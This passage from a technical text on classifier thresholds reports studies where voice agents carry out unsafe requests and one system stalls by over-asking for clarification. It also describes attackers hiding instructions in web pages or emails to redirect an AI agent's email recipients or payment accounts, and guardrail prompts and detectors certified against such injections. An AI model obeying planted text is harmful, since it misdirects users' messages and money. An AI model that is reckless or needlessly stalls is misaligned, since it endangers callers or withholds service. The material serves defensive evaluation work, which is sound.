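An operator with no labels for a new category might borrow a threshold that worked on others. In 2024, Bendou and colleagues tested this with CLIP by taking a cutoff on raw similarity from ImageNet tasks and applying it to plant and animal photographs, in categories ranging from single species to whole kingdoms. The broader the category, the less similar its images were to its name. For example, a photograph of a finch matches "finch" more closely than it matches "animal". A cutoff suited to mid-sized groups is therefore too high for broad ones, where it misses members, and too low for single species, where it lets in lookalikes.

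The borrowed cutoff was far from the best one for some datasets and some levels of the classification, though the averages largely hide this. Across six datasets, its average macro-F1 was 78.8%, and adjusting the cutoff for each image raised that only to 79.6%.

A softmax score has a different weakness, because it depends on the other captions in the list. In the earlier X-ray example, similarities of 0.27 to the pneumonia caption and 0.25 to the healthy one gave pneumonia a score of 0.88. If the hospital adds a caption for tuberculosis and the image has a similarity of 0.26 to it, the pneumonia score becomes

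1 / (1 + e^−1 + e^−2) = 0.67

Neither the image nor the pneumonia caption has changed, but a threshold of 0.7 would now miss the case.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured this effect on CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. With 250 categories in the list, they set a cutoff on the softmax score so that the correct category passed for 90% of images. When they added 750 categories that none of the images belonged to, the correct category passed for only 78% to 80% of images, so misses roughly doubled. They also tested a rule that adds up the scores from the highest down to the category in question and sets the cutoff on that sum. Under this rule, the share of images whose correct category passed fell by at most 3.7 percentage points, because most of the new categories ranked below the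 correct one.

### Classes that fail behind a good average

In their main experiment, Sharma and Dutta tested what happens to individual classes when the images change. Each model listed plausible labels for an image, and a threshold controlled the length of the list. Coverage is the share of images whose correct label is on the list, so 1 minus coverage is a miss rate. They calibrated the threshold for 90% coverage on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then applied it to sketches of the same kinds.

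Overall coverage on the sketches was about 0.86 for all three models, which many operators would accept, but it was zero for the worst class and below 0.70 for 10% to 12% of classes. With about 50 sketches per class, chance can't explain so many low values. In simulations where every class had a true coverage of 0.90, it was rare for even one of the thousand classes to fall below 0.70.

If the classes were kinds of threat, the filter would miss 14% of threats overall and every example of one kind. The problem would show up in H only if that kind had a large share of the total weight.

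Results on the calibration photographs didn't show which classes would fail on sketches. A class's coverage on sketches was strongly correlated with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class (0.68 to 0.72), but hardly at all with its accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs (0.06 to 0.19). Larger models didn't solve the problem. The largest version of CLIP that Sharma and Dutta tested classified 61% of the sketches correctly, against 48% for the smallest, but 11% of classes still had coverage below 0.70, against 12% for the smallest.

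A class's coverage can also fall far below the target without any change in the data. When the researchers calibrated and tested CLIP on photographs of 196 car models, overall coverage matched the target of 0.90, but the worst class had coverage of 0.18. Some classes are much harder than others, so they can fail from the start, and changing the data can add to these failures.

### Scores too coarse to tune

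Even when the data stay the same, moving the threshold changes few of some classifiers' decisions, as with the zero-shot Gemma 3 in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. That benchmark has a category of "sensitive" items, on which the human annotators often disagreed. A calibrated model would give many of these items middling scores, but Gemma and two specialised guard models often gave them scores near 0 or 1.

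In the prompt experiments, Gemma 3 12B with a typical prompt was right 75% of the time on UnsafeBench, but its average confidence was 99%, and 94.5% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 could therefore correct at most 5.5% of its errors. The useful thresholds would all be very close to 0 or 1, and a grid in steps of 0.05 would skip most of them.

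Some commercial moderation services return even coarser scores, either a level such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7. If a threshold of 4 exceeds the limit on misses and a threshold of 3 flags more items than moderators can review, there is no threshold in between to choose.

Calibration can make scores coarser too. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a step function to the labelled data, so all the scores on one step become equal. For one Llama prompt, a threshold on the raw scores gave exactly 5.0% false alarms on the training images. After isotonic calibration, the closest threshold within the limit gave 2.5%. Averaging scores across several prompts has the opposite effect, because inputs that tie under one wording often differ under another. With averaged scores, all seven models had a threshold that gave 5.0% false alarms.

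### Certifying prompts instead of thresholds

Many hosted language models provide no score, so the operator can adjust only the prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* treats each prompt as a candidate in the way that Learn Then Test treats thresholds. Its simpler procedure has four steps:

1. Have a prompt-writing program produce 20 candidate prompts from training data.
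2. Run each prompt on separate labelled attacks and calculate an upper bound on its miss rate.
3. Discard every prompt whose bound exceeds the limit α.
4. From the rest, choose the prompt that lets the most harmless requests through.

Unlike thresholds, prompts have no natural order from cautious to lax. If one prompt passes, we can't infer whether the next will, so the procedure divides δ by the number of candidate prompts. With δ at 10% and a limit of 10%, a prompt that misses no attacks needs 22 labelled attacks to pass if it is the only candidate, and 51 if it is one of 20.

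The procedure also fails if none of the 20 prompts is good enough. A second version therefore rewrites prompts as it goes, using attacks that earlier prompts missed and harmless requests that they blocked. However, a search with access to every certification result might find prompts that fit the certification attacks by luck. To prevent this, the procedure takes the rewriting examples only from training data, tests each new prompt on that data first, and receives only restricted or rounded results from the certification data.

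The researchers tested both versions on two sets of prompt injections, with two OpenAI models as judges and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The fixed pool produced a certified prompt in 8 of 12 settings and the rewriting version in all 12. All 20 certified prompts stayed within their limits on test data. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on attacks hidden in outside text such as emails:

| Limit on missed attacks | Fixed pool: attacks missed | Fixed pool: harmless passed | Rewriting: attacks missed | Rewriting: harmless passed |
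|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |

The unoptimised prompt missed 60% of the attacks and passed 90% of the harmless requests. At the strictest limit, the rewriting version was much more cautious than the limit required, blocking 42% of harmless requests. Limits of 10% to 30% would be too loose for the most serious harms.

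A prompt's certificate, like a threshold's, may not hold under new conditions. According to the paper, a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. An operator who switches to a newer model has to certify the prompt again, even if the newer model is better on average.

### What each remedy assumes

#### Freezing or averaging prompts

The easiest precaution is to freeze the exact prompt, the model version, the list of captions and any calibration curve. This keeps the scorer constant, provided the company hosting the model doesn't update it unannounced. The operator can check for such updates by periodically rerunning a fixed set of labelled cases, since any change in their scores means the scorer has changed. Freezing the scorer doesn't protect against changes in the incoming cases.

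Operators should also choose the prompt before using the calibration sample. If they use it to choose among 15 prompts, they need to divide δ by 15. With 100 positives, a 10% limit on plain misses and δ at 5%, this reduces the misses the order-statistic rule allows from 4 to 2.

Averaging the scores from several prompts makes the result depend less on any one wording. In 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the average of the 15 prompts had a lower log loss than the best single prompt, and averaging three prompts typically achieved 60% of the full improvement. With labels for calibration, a single well-chosen prompt did better than the average on the original benchmark for all seven models, but the average did better on the other benchmark for six. Averaging requires several queries per input, though, and it doesn't keep the error rate at a fixed threshold stable, since false alarms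 still rose to 17.4%.

#### Reweighting for a known shift

If the mix of cases changes in a known way, the operator can reweight the old sample to match. Each positive i receives a factor v_i, its type's share of harmful cases in the new stream divided by that type's share in the sample:

H_new(τ) = Σ v_i · w_i · 1{s(x_i) < τ} / Σ v_i · w_i

Suppose a sample has 80 threats in English and 20 in Burmese, all with the same severity weight. The filter misses 4 of the English threats and 5 of the Burmese ones, a miss rate of 9%. To estimate the miss rate on a platform where half the threats are in Burmese, we count each English case 0.625 times and each Burmese case 2.5 times. The estimate rises to 15%, so the filter would exceed a 10% limit that it met on the sample. Such a gap between languages is realistic, since *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that safeguard models performed worst in Tamil and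 Burmese.

The calculation assumes that threats in each language score as they did before and that only the proportions have changed. It also requires knowing the mix of harmful cases on the new platform, which the operator can rarely know without labelling some. Unequal reweighting factors make the estimate noisier, so these 100 cases give about the same precision as 64 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a type of case that the sample lacks, so a sample of photographs can't show how a model scores sketches.

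#### Labelling local data

Labels from the new setting are the most direct remedy and the most expensive. Sharma and Dutta compared several ways of adapting CLIP to sketches:

| Method | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photographs | 0.86 | 0 | 27 |
| A threshold for each class, from photographs | 0.87 | 0 | 45 |
| Adjusting the scores with unlabelled sketches | 0.90 | 0 | 28 |
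| A threshold for each class, from labelled sketches | 0.91 | 0.75 | 39 |

The third method, Conf-OT, brought average coverage back to its target without any new labels, but coverage for the worst class remained at zero. An operator who watched only the average would have concluded that the problem was solved. The worst class improved only with labelled sketches from every class. With 15 sketches per class, or 15,000 in all, its coverage was still only about 0.53. With five or fewer per class, there were too few to set a threshold, so the method listed all 1,000 labels for every image.

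A filter with one harmful category needs far fewer labels than this. Each new setting again requires at least 29 labeled positives, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. If several kinds of harm have separate limits, each kind needs its own positives.

An operator without local labels might calibrate on data that is harder for the model than the data the filter will classify. A threshold calibrated on sketches gave an overall coverage of about 0.93 on photographs, above the target of 0.90. But the operator must know in advance which data is harder, and Sharma and Dutta offer no general way to tell.

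#### Monitoring and recalibrating

An operator can track the filter's flag rate without labelling any inputs. The published error rates imply that the calibrated Llama classifier flagged about 12% of UnsafeBench's test images and 3% of HoliSafe-Bench, although HoliSafe-Bench contained slightly more unsafe content. A drop that large on a live platform would be a reason to investigate, but it could also mean that users were sending fewer threats, so the flag rate can't measure H. A failure limited to one class might also not show up in the flag rate.

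Measuring misses requires labeling unflagged messages, and harmful ones can be rare among them. If one unflagged message in 10,000 is harmful, a random check of 10,000 finds one on average. Recalibration is also slow when harmful messages are rare. A platform that finds five severe threats a month would need about six months to collect 29, and the data could change again in that time.

While the labels accumulate, the operator can lower the threshold. As long as the scorer stays the same, H can't rise as τ falls, whatever has happened to the data. But when the model barely recognises a class, lowering the threshold can add many false positives for little protection. When Sharma and Dutta raised the coverage target for CLIP from 90% to 99.9%, coverage of the worst class of sketches rose only from 0 to 0.31, and the average list of candidate labels grew to 453 out of 1,000.

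Another stopgap is to let the classifier decide only the clear cases and send the rest to people. When the researchers kept only sketches with at most five labels on the list, 47% to 74% remained, depending on the model, and coverage on those was between 0.88 and 0.90. Reviewers would have to handle the other 26% to 53%, and the coverage figure is an observed result, without a guarantee.

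## Average accuracy against rare severe errors

In the worked example, tightening the limit on H from 0.36 to 0.10 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3. The filter then catches 19 more harmful messages but raises 72 more false alarms, a net increase of 53 errors. Accuracy weights all errors equally, so it falls from 95.4% to 90.1%. F1 falls from 0.758 to 0.648. The filter is worse by both measures, although it now misses 2 severe messages instead of 8.

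### The price of a tighter limit

An operator can plot the best achievable F1 against the limit α to see how they trade off. F1 falls in steps as the limit tightens. It stays at 0.758 until α drops below 0.357, then falls to 0.745, and falls again to 0.648 when α drops below 0.257. Between steps, tightening the limit does not lower F1. For example, an operator who had chosen a limit of 0.25 could promise 0.10 instead without moving the threshold.

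The marginal cost of tightening is the F1 lost at a step divided by the reduction in H:

| Change in τ | Accuracy afterwards | Reduction in H | F1 lost | F1 lost per unit of H | False alarms per unit of weight saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 94.4% | 0.100 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 90.1% | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.1 | 69.8% | 0.089 | 0.254 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 10.0% | 0.007 | 0.212 | 30 | 300 |

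The last column is easier to judge than the F1 figures. A severe message has a weight of 10, so lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 84 false alarms each time it prevents as much harm as one severe miss. An operator who would accept 50 false alarms to prevent a severe miss should stop at 0.3, and one who would accept 100 should go on to 0.1.

The number of false alarms added per unit of harm weight avoided can depend on very few messages. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 avoids a weight of 25, and two severe messages account for 20 of that. If one of them had scored below 0.1, the change would have added 14 false alarms per unit instead of 8.4.

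Marwah and colleagues show the trade-off between misses and false alarms on a plot of precision against recall. They count each miss as a fixed number of false alarms and draw lines joining points with the same weighted total of errors. The best threshold is where the classifier's curve meets the line with the lowest total. In the example, with all misses weighted equally, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 lie on the same line when a miss counts as two false alarms. The operator must choose this weight before drawing the lines, whereas the staircase shows the available trade-offs first, so the operator can decide afterwards.

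### High averages with dangerous errors

A language model used in air traffic control can score well on average and still make severe errors, because most of the danger comes from misunderstanding a few words in each instruction. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models zero-shot on 1,000 transcribed ground-control messages from Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify the type of instruction and details such as the taxiway, the runway and the callsign (the aircraft's name on the radio). Five tower controllers in Beijing rated how much each kind of error would matter, which gave weights from 1.00 for a callsign to 0.05 for a greeting.

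GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.77 on the details, but it got the instruction type and every critical detail right in only 42% of messages, the highest share of any model. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest harm-weighted score, 0.69, and got 25% of messages fully right. The F1 gives each of 11 kinds of detail equal weight, so getting every runway wrong would lower it by at most 0.09. Qwen-Plus identified fewer than a fifth of the runways and still had an F1 of 0.64.

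The weights made little difference to these scores. GPT-5.1's F1 on the details was 0.773 without them and 0.770 with them. The large drop came from requiring everything critical in a message to be right.

In a larger evaluation, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether controllers judge errors in that way. They ran eight models on 500 messages and weighted the details in each message using severity ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. Their score is a weighted geometric mean, in which each missed detail multiplies the score by 0.00001 raised to the power of that detail's share of the weight. A wrong name for the control unit, with 8% of the weight in one message, cuts the score to 0.39, compared with 0.92 under an ordinary weighted average. A wrong altitude, with 32% of the weight in another message, cuts it to 0.02, compared with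 0.68.

GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average of the same items. The controllers' ratings of how acceptable 200 of the outputs would be in practice are better evidence. These ratings correlated at 0.44 with F1, 0.59 with the ordinary weighted average and 0.68 with the geometric score. Adding weights brought the measure closer to expert judgement, and using a geometric mean, which keeps minor successes from offsetting a grave error, brought it closer still.

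The same study also tested models on 1,000 readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. The researchers put errors into 700 of them, far more than real traffic contains. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus were almost equally good at extracting details (geometric scores of 0.338 and 0.343) and at telling correct readbacks from wrong ones (79% and 78% accuracy). But GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 46% of the readbacks, and Qwen-Plus in 5%. Llama 3.1 8B underrated it in only 3%, probably because it treated nearly everything as dangerous. It was 71% accurate at telling correct readbacks from wrong ones, one percentage point better than a model that called every readback wrong.

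*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports a similar divergence among AI agents that handle phone calls. Its benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. In each one, the caller's words stay the same, and only a change in sound changes the correct action. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have the power disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. None of the 28 systems applied the hold that the rules for vulnerable customers require. Overall, the systems carried out the routine request on 41% of the calls where the sound made protective action necessary, and took unnecessary protective action on 12% of ordinary calls.

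Mangla scored risk by multiplying the severity of each call, from 1 for poor service to 10 for danger to life, by a weight for how bad the response was. Carrying out an unsafe request had a weight of 1, unnecessary protection had 0.2, and asking a question or handing the call over had 0.1. Across the 28 systems and four reference systems, the correlation between the rankings by accuracy and by risk was only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order.

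| System | Average credit on calls with a relevant sound | Risk per 100 calls | Unsafe requests carried out | Unnecessary protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.57 | 9.6 | 38% | 14% |
| Inkling | 0.47 | 8.2 | 23% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live | 0.47 | 11.8 | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.33 | 18.1 | 70% | 11% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.16 | 9.0 | 9% | 5% |

Inkling and Gemini 2.5 Live earned the same average credit, but Gemini 2.5 Live had over 40% more risk. Nemotron had one of the lowest risks because it asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed protection, but its strict accuracy was only 9%. Mangla writes that "risk alone rewards paralysis". Similarly, a limit on H alone favors flagging everything.

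The ranking stayed the same when Mangla changed the severity weights from 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. It was much more sensitive to the penalty for asking a question, and raising that to half the penalty for an unsafe action reordered the middle of the table.

These studies compare different models, so they don't measure how much average accuracy a single model loses when its threshold is moved. They show that an operator can't infer a model's rate of severe errors from its average score, even a fairly high one.

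### How a weighted average can still miss grave harm

H gives severe cases more weight, but it is still an average, so catching many mild messages can make up for missing a severe one. In the worked example, a limit of 0.10 allows a missed weight of 28, which could be 28 mild messages, or two severe ones and eight mild ones.

The allowance also grows with the number of mild cases. Suppose the sample had 800 mild messages instead of 80, with the same 20 severe ones. The total weight would be 1,000 and the limit would allow a missed weight of 100, so a filter that caught every mild message could miss 10 of the 20 severe ones. In general,

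highest possible severe miss rate = α / (severe cases' share of the total weight)

That share is 71% in the original example, so the ceiling is 14%. With 800 mild messages, the share falls to 20% and the ceiling rises to 50%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for AI agents that send emails and make payments, and measures its effects. Each action has several fields. Text from a web page may influence the body of an email, but it should never determine its recipient or the account that receives a payment. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page tries to change those fields. A detector scores each field by how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced it, and the system allows the field if the score is low enough.

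Recipients, accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on the violation rate averaged over all fields could therefore permit a rate of about 8% on targets. On one benchmark, a method with a 10% limit on the average rate kept the overall rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to hold target violations to 1%, using recorded actions from six language models. Four methods used a single threshold for all fields but weighted the fields differently, some giving extra weight to risky or rare ones. All four exceeded 1% on at least one model, and the highest violation rate was 21.2%. One method cut utility, the share of tasks completed when the system rejects flagged actions, to 0.4% on one model. Separate thresholds for each kind of field kept violations between 0% and 0.3%, with utility between 9.4% and 14.9%.

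The detector in that comparison had access to the attacker's text, which no real system would have. A detector that could run in practice also kept violations to 0.3% or less when the limit was 2%. But with this detector and separate thresholds, the system completed only 9.9% of tasks, compared with 35.1% with no defence. Much of this loss came from rejecting whole actions. When the system instead replaced a flagged field with a trusted value, it completed 25.2% of tasks.

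A simpler defence that applied a fixed threshold to individual fields completed more tasks (27.2% with rejection) and was about as safe on familiar attacks. On new attacks and models, it stayed within the limit in 61% of the tests, while the separately calibrated thresholds stayed within it in all of them.

### A limit for each severity class

Hierarchical Neyman–Pearson classification gives each severity class its own limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, developed it to sort patients into severe, moderate and healthy groups. For each class except the lowest, the designer limits the probability that the classifier puts a case into a less severe class. A moderation system could apply it like this:

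1. Score each message for severe harm, and send it to the urgent queue if the score reaches a first threshold.
2. Score the remaining messages for mild harm against harmlessness, and flag those that reach a second threshold.
3. Let the rest through.

The order-statistic rule uses only severe examples to set the highest safe value for the first threshold. The second threshold depends on the mild examples that the first step didn't send to the urgent queue. Sending a mild message to that queue doesn't underestimate its severity, so each one sent there allows a looser second threshold. Raising the first threshold can increase or reduce the remaining errors, so the method searches combinations of thresholds within the limits and keeps the one with the fewest such errors. On data from 864 patients, the method kept the chance of underestimating severity within the limits for several ways of representing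 the data.

*HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a software package that makes this fairly easy to try. It lets users supply scores from an existing model, so an operator could use a zero-shot classifier with one description for credible death threats and another for insults.

The separate scores are important because a single threshold on a single score has to be set for the class that is hardest to protect, even if a higher threshold would be acceptable for the others. Suppose the operator in the worked example accepts missing 10% of severe messages and 20% of mild ones. A threshold of 0.5 misses 15% of the mild messages, which is acceptable, but it also misses 30% of the severe ones. The operator therefore has to use 0.3 for both, which adds 52 false alarms.

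Each limit also needs its own sample. To certify a 5% limit on severe errors with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 59 severe cases, however many mild ones are available. In the tool-call study, the labelled samples contained between 0 and 22 fields that held passwords or other credentials. Rahman and colleagues had to pool these with other high-risk fields, so the certificate covered the pool, not credentials on their own. The system let no credential violations through, but there were too few cases to support a 1% limit.

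### Limits on the worst losses

A tail limit controls the average loss among the worst cases instead of all cases, usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 90% level, CVaR is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* also allows mixtures, such as 95% of the ordinary average plus 5% of this tail average.

We can apply it to the 100 harmful messages in the example by assigning a loss of 1 to a missed severe message, 0.1 to a missed mild one and 0 to a caught one. The filter at τ = 0.3 and a hypothetical filter that misses 27 mild messages and no severe ones both have an H of 0.096.

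| | τ = 0.3: 2 severe and 7 mild missed | Invented filter: 27 mild missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, all 100 messages | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Average loss, worst 10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Average loss, worst 5 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The tail average distinguishes between two filters with the same H. However, the filter at τ = 0.3 misses only nine messages, so all its losses fall within the worst ten, and its tail average is ten times its ordinary average. For any classifier that misses fewer than a tenth of positives, a limit on the worst tenth is only a rescaled limit on H. The tail average adds information beyond H only if the operator chooses a tail narrower than the miss rate.

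If lowering the threshold never increases any case's loss, it never increases the average of the worst losses either, so a tail limit, like a limit on H, gives a feasible set with one boundary. To certify a threshold, *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* sorts the losses on the labelled sample and adds an imaginary worst case, as conformal risk control does. It then simulates, usually 5,000 times, how the sample might differ from the true distribution. A threshold passes if the risk stays within the limit in at least 95% of the simulations, with an allowance for simulation error. The imaginary case counts about ten times as much in an average over the worst tenth as in an average over everything, so certifying the same numerical limit takes about ten times as many cases.

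*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to tail averages, but its guarantee still requires monotone losses and new data that resemble the old. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold round by round to respond to shifts in the data. The paper tested this method on a filter that rejects toxic answers from a language model, with simulated shifts towards more extreme toxicity. A toxicity model, rather than human raters, judged severity, and a deliberately biased copy of that model supplied the filter's scores.

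### A second score for severity

A category score is a poor substitute for a severity score. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) used OpenAI's moderation scores for self-harm to sort texts into four levels of suicide risk: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. The researchers set cutoffs at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 after inspecting the score distribution. The scores for ideation and behaviour overlapped so much that no fixed cutoff could cleanly separate the two levels.

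Some moderation models predict severity directly. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines four severity levels for each of 11 topics. Under invasion of privacy, for example, general discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and instructions ready to act on are level 4. The numeric risk score from *FlexGuard* could serve the same purpose.

With a second score, a filter can be more cautious only where the possible harm is great. Suppose the operator in the worked example flags everything that scores 0.5 or more, and also flags messages between 0.1 and 0.5 if a severity model rates them as grave. That band contains 6 severe messages, 10 mild ones and 262 harmless ones. If the severity model picks out 5, 2 and 40 of them, the results are:

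| | Single threshold, τ = 0.3 | Two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Severe missed | 2 | 1 |
| Mild missed | 7 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 78 |
| H | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| F1 | 0.648 | 0.667 |

The gain depends on the severity model rejecting most of the harmless messages in the band, and the operator would have to check this on labelled severe cases. The limit on H remains easy to apply because lowering either threshold can only add flags. If a pair of thresholds satisfies the limit, it will still be satisfied after one or both are lowered.

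The response to a flag can also depend on which score triggered it. *MultiRisk* checks several scores in order of priority, and the first one over its threshold determines what the system does. A high score for unsafe content might lead to a refusal, while a high score for uncertainty might only add a warning at the top of the answer. Each response has its own limit, so a provider can restrict refusals more tightly than warnings.

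### Human review of uncertain cases

An operator can also use two thresholds on one score. In the worked example, the filter could block messages that score 0.7 or more, let through those below 0.3, and send the rest to moderators. Moderators would then review 6 severe messages, 13 mild ones and 72 harmless ones.

If the moderators judge all 91 messages correctly, H is 0.096, the same as at τ = 0.3, but the system wrongly blocks 18 messages instead of 90. Accuracy rises to 97.3% and F1 to 0.87, which no single threshold in the example can match. This requires moderators to review 91 of every 1,000 messages.

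The result depends heavily on the moderators. If they miss a tenth of the harm weight in their queue, H rises to 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.10. They also can't catch the two severe messages that scored below 0.3, because those messages never reach the queue. Review therefore works best when the classifier's mistakes have intermediate scores, but many zero-shot models make their mistakes with scores close to 0 or 1.

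### The case against very strict limits

H doesn't count false alarms, so a limit on H doesn't restrict them, even though they can defeat the purpose of the filter. Marwah and colleagues describe alarm fatigue in security teams, where frequent false alarms lead people to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. In the worked example, if the extra flags at τ = 0.1 made moderators overlook a tenth of the flagged harm, that would cancel the benefit of lowering the threshold from 0.3.

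Moderators' burden is much heavier when harmful messages are rarer. In the example, one message in ten is harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, lowering τ from 0.7 to 0.3 would add about 420 false alarms for each additional harmful message caught, instead of about 4. Moderators would read about 110 flagged messages to find one harmful message at 0.3, compared with about 29 at 0.7. Marwah and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate this burden because they look at a filter's high detection rate and forget how rare real threats are.

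False alarms do harm too. When a phishing filter blocks a legitimate website, it hurts the site's owner as well as its visitors. A false alarm about a threat could bring the police to someone's door, and a false diagnosis of tuberculosis could mean months of unnecessary drugs. Filters that are too strict about self-harm may silence people who are asking for help. In some tasks, handling a false alarm may be as bad as missing a real case, or worse. Marwah and colleagues give the example of detecting port scans, in which an outsider probes a network for openings.

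These false alarms are a reason to consider the staircase as well as the harm when setting α. In the example, a limit of 0.10 adds about one false alarm for each unit of weight saved. A limit of 0 requires flagging everything, and the last step adds 300 false alarms per unit. A strict limit is easier to defend when a flag leads to something mild and reversible, such as a short delay or a second automatic check.

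### Why a better score can help when a threshold cannot

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another, but it can't separate cases that the classifier scores alike. In an extreme example from VoxParity, two versions of a call have the same transcript but need different actions, so any score based on the transcript is the same for both, and every threshold flags both or neither. When Mangla gave systems only the transcript, none handled both versions of any such scenario correctly. With the audio, the best system handled both correctly in 35% of scenarios. Across the 23 systems that could use either input, the share of unsafe requests carried out was 12 percentage points lower with audio, and unnecessary protection did not increase.

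Training can also improve the ranking of severe cases. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on air traffic messages in two ways. One method penalised all errors equally, and the other penalised errors on altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns more heavily.

| Qwen3-8B | F1 | Geometric score | Every critical detail right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8% |
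| Trained with equal penalties | 0.700 | 0.515 | 40% |
| Trained with heavier penalties for critical errors | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58% |

The heavier penalties raised F1 along with the other two measures, so reducing dangerous errors didn't lower average accuracy here. A fine-tuned model is no longer zero-shot, but a better prompt can help without any training. Adding aviation rules and worked examples to GPT-4o mini's prompt cut the share of readbacks whose danger it underrated from 46% to 5%. Its accuracy in telling correct readbacks from wrong ones rose from 79% to 80%, though it became somewhat worse at naming the type of error.

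The tool-call study shows the same effect with the limit held fixed. When attackers disguised their text, one detector ranked violations worse than chance. Rahman and colleagues still kept target violations within 2%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of the harmless fields. A detector that compared short runs of characters instead of exact text reduced that share to 64% under the same limit.

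A higher overall ranking score doesn't guarantee a smaller burden on harmless cases. A third detector ranked violations above harmless fields 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the character-based one, yet it interfered with 77% of harmless fields. The ranking score reflects the whole range of scores, while the burden depends on how many harmless cases score above the lowest-scoring violations that the limit requires the system to catch. An operator choosing between two models or prompts should therefore find the threshold at which each one meets the limit and compare their false alarms at those thresholds.
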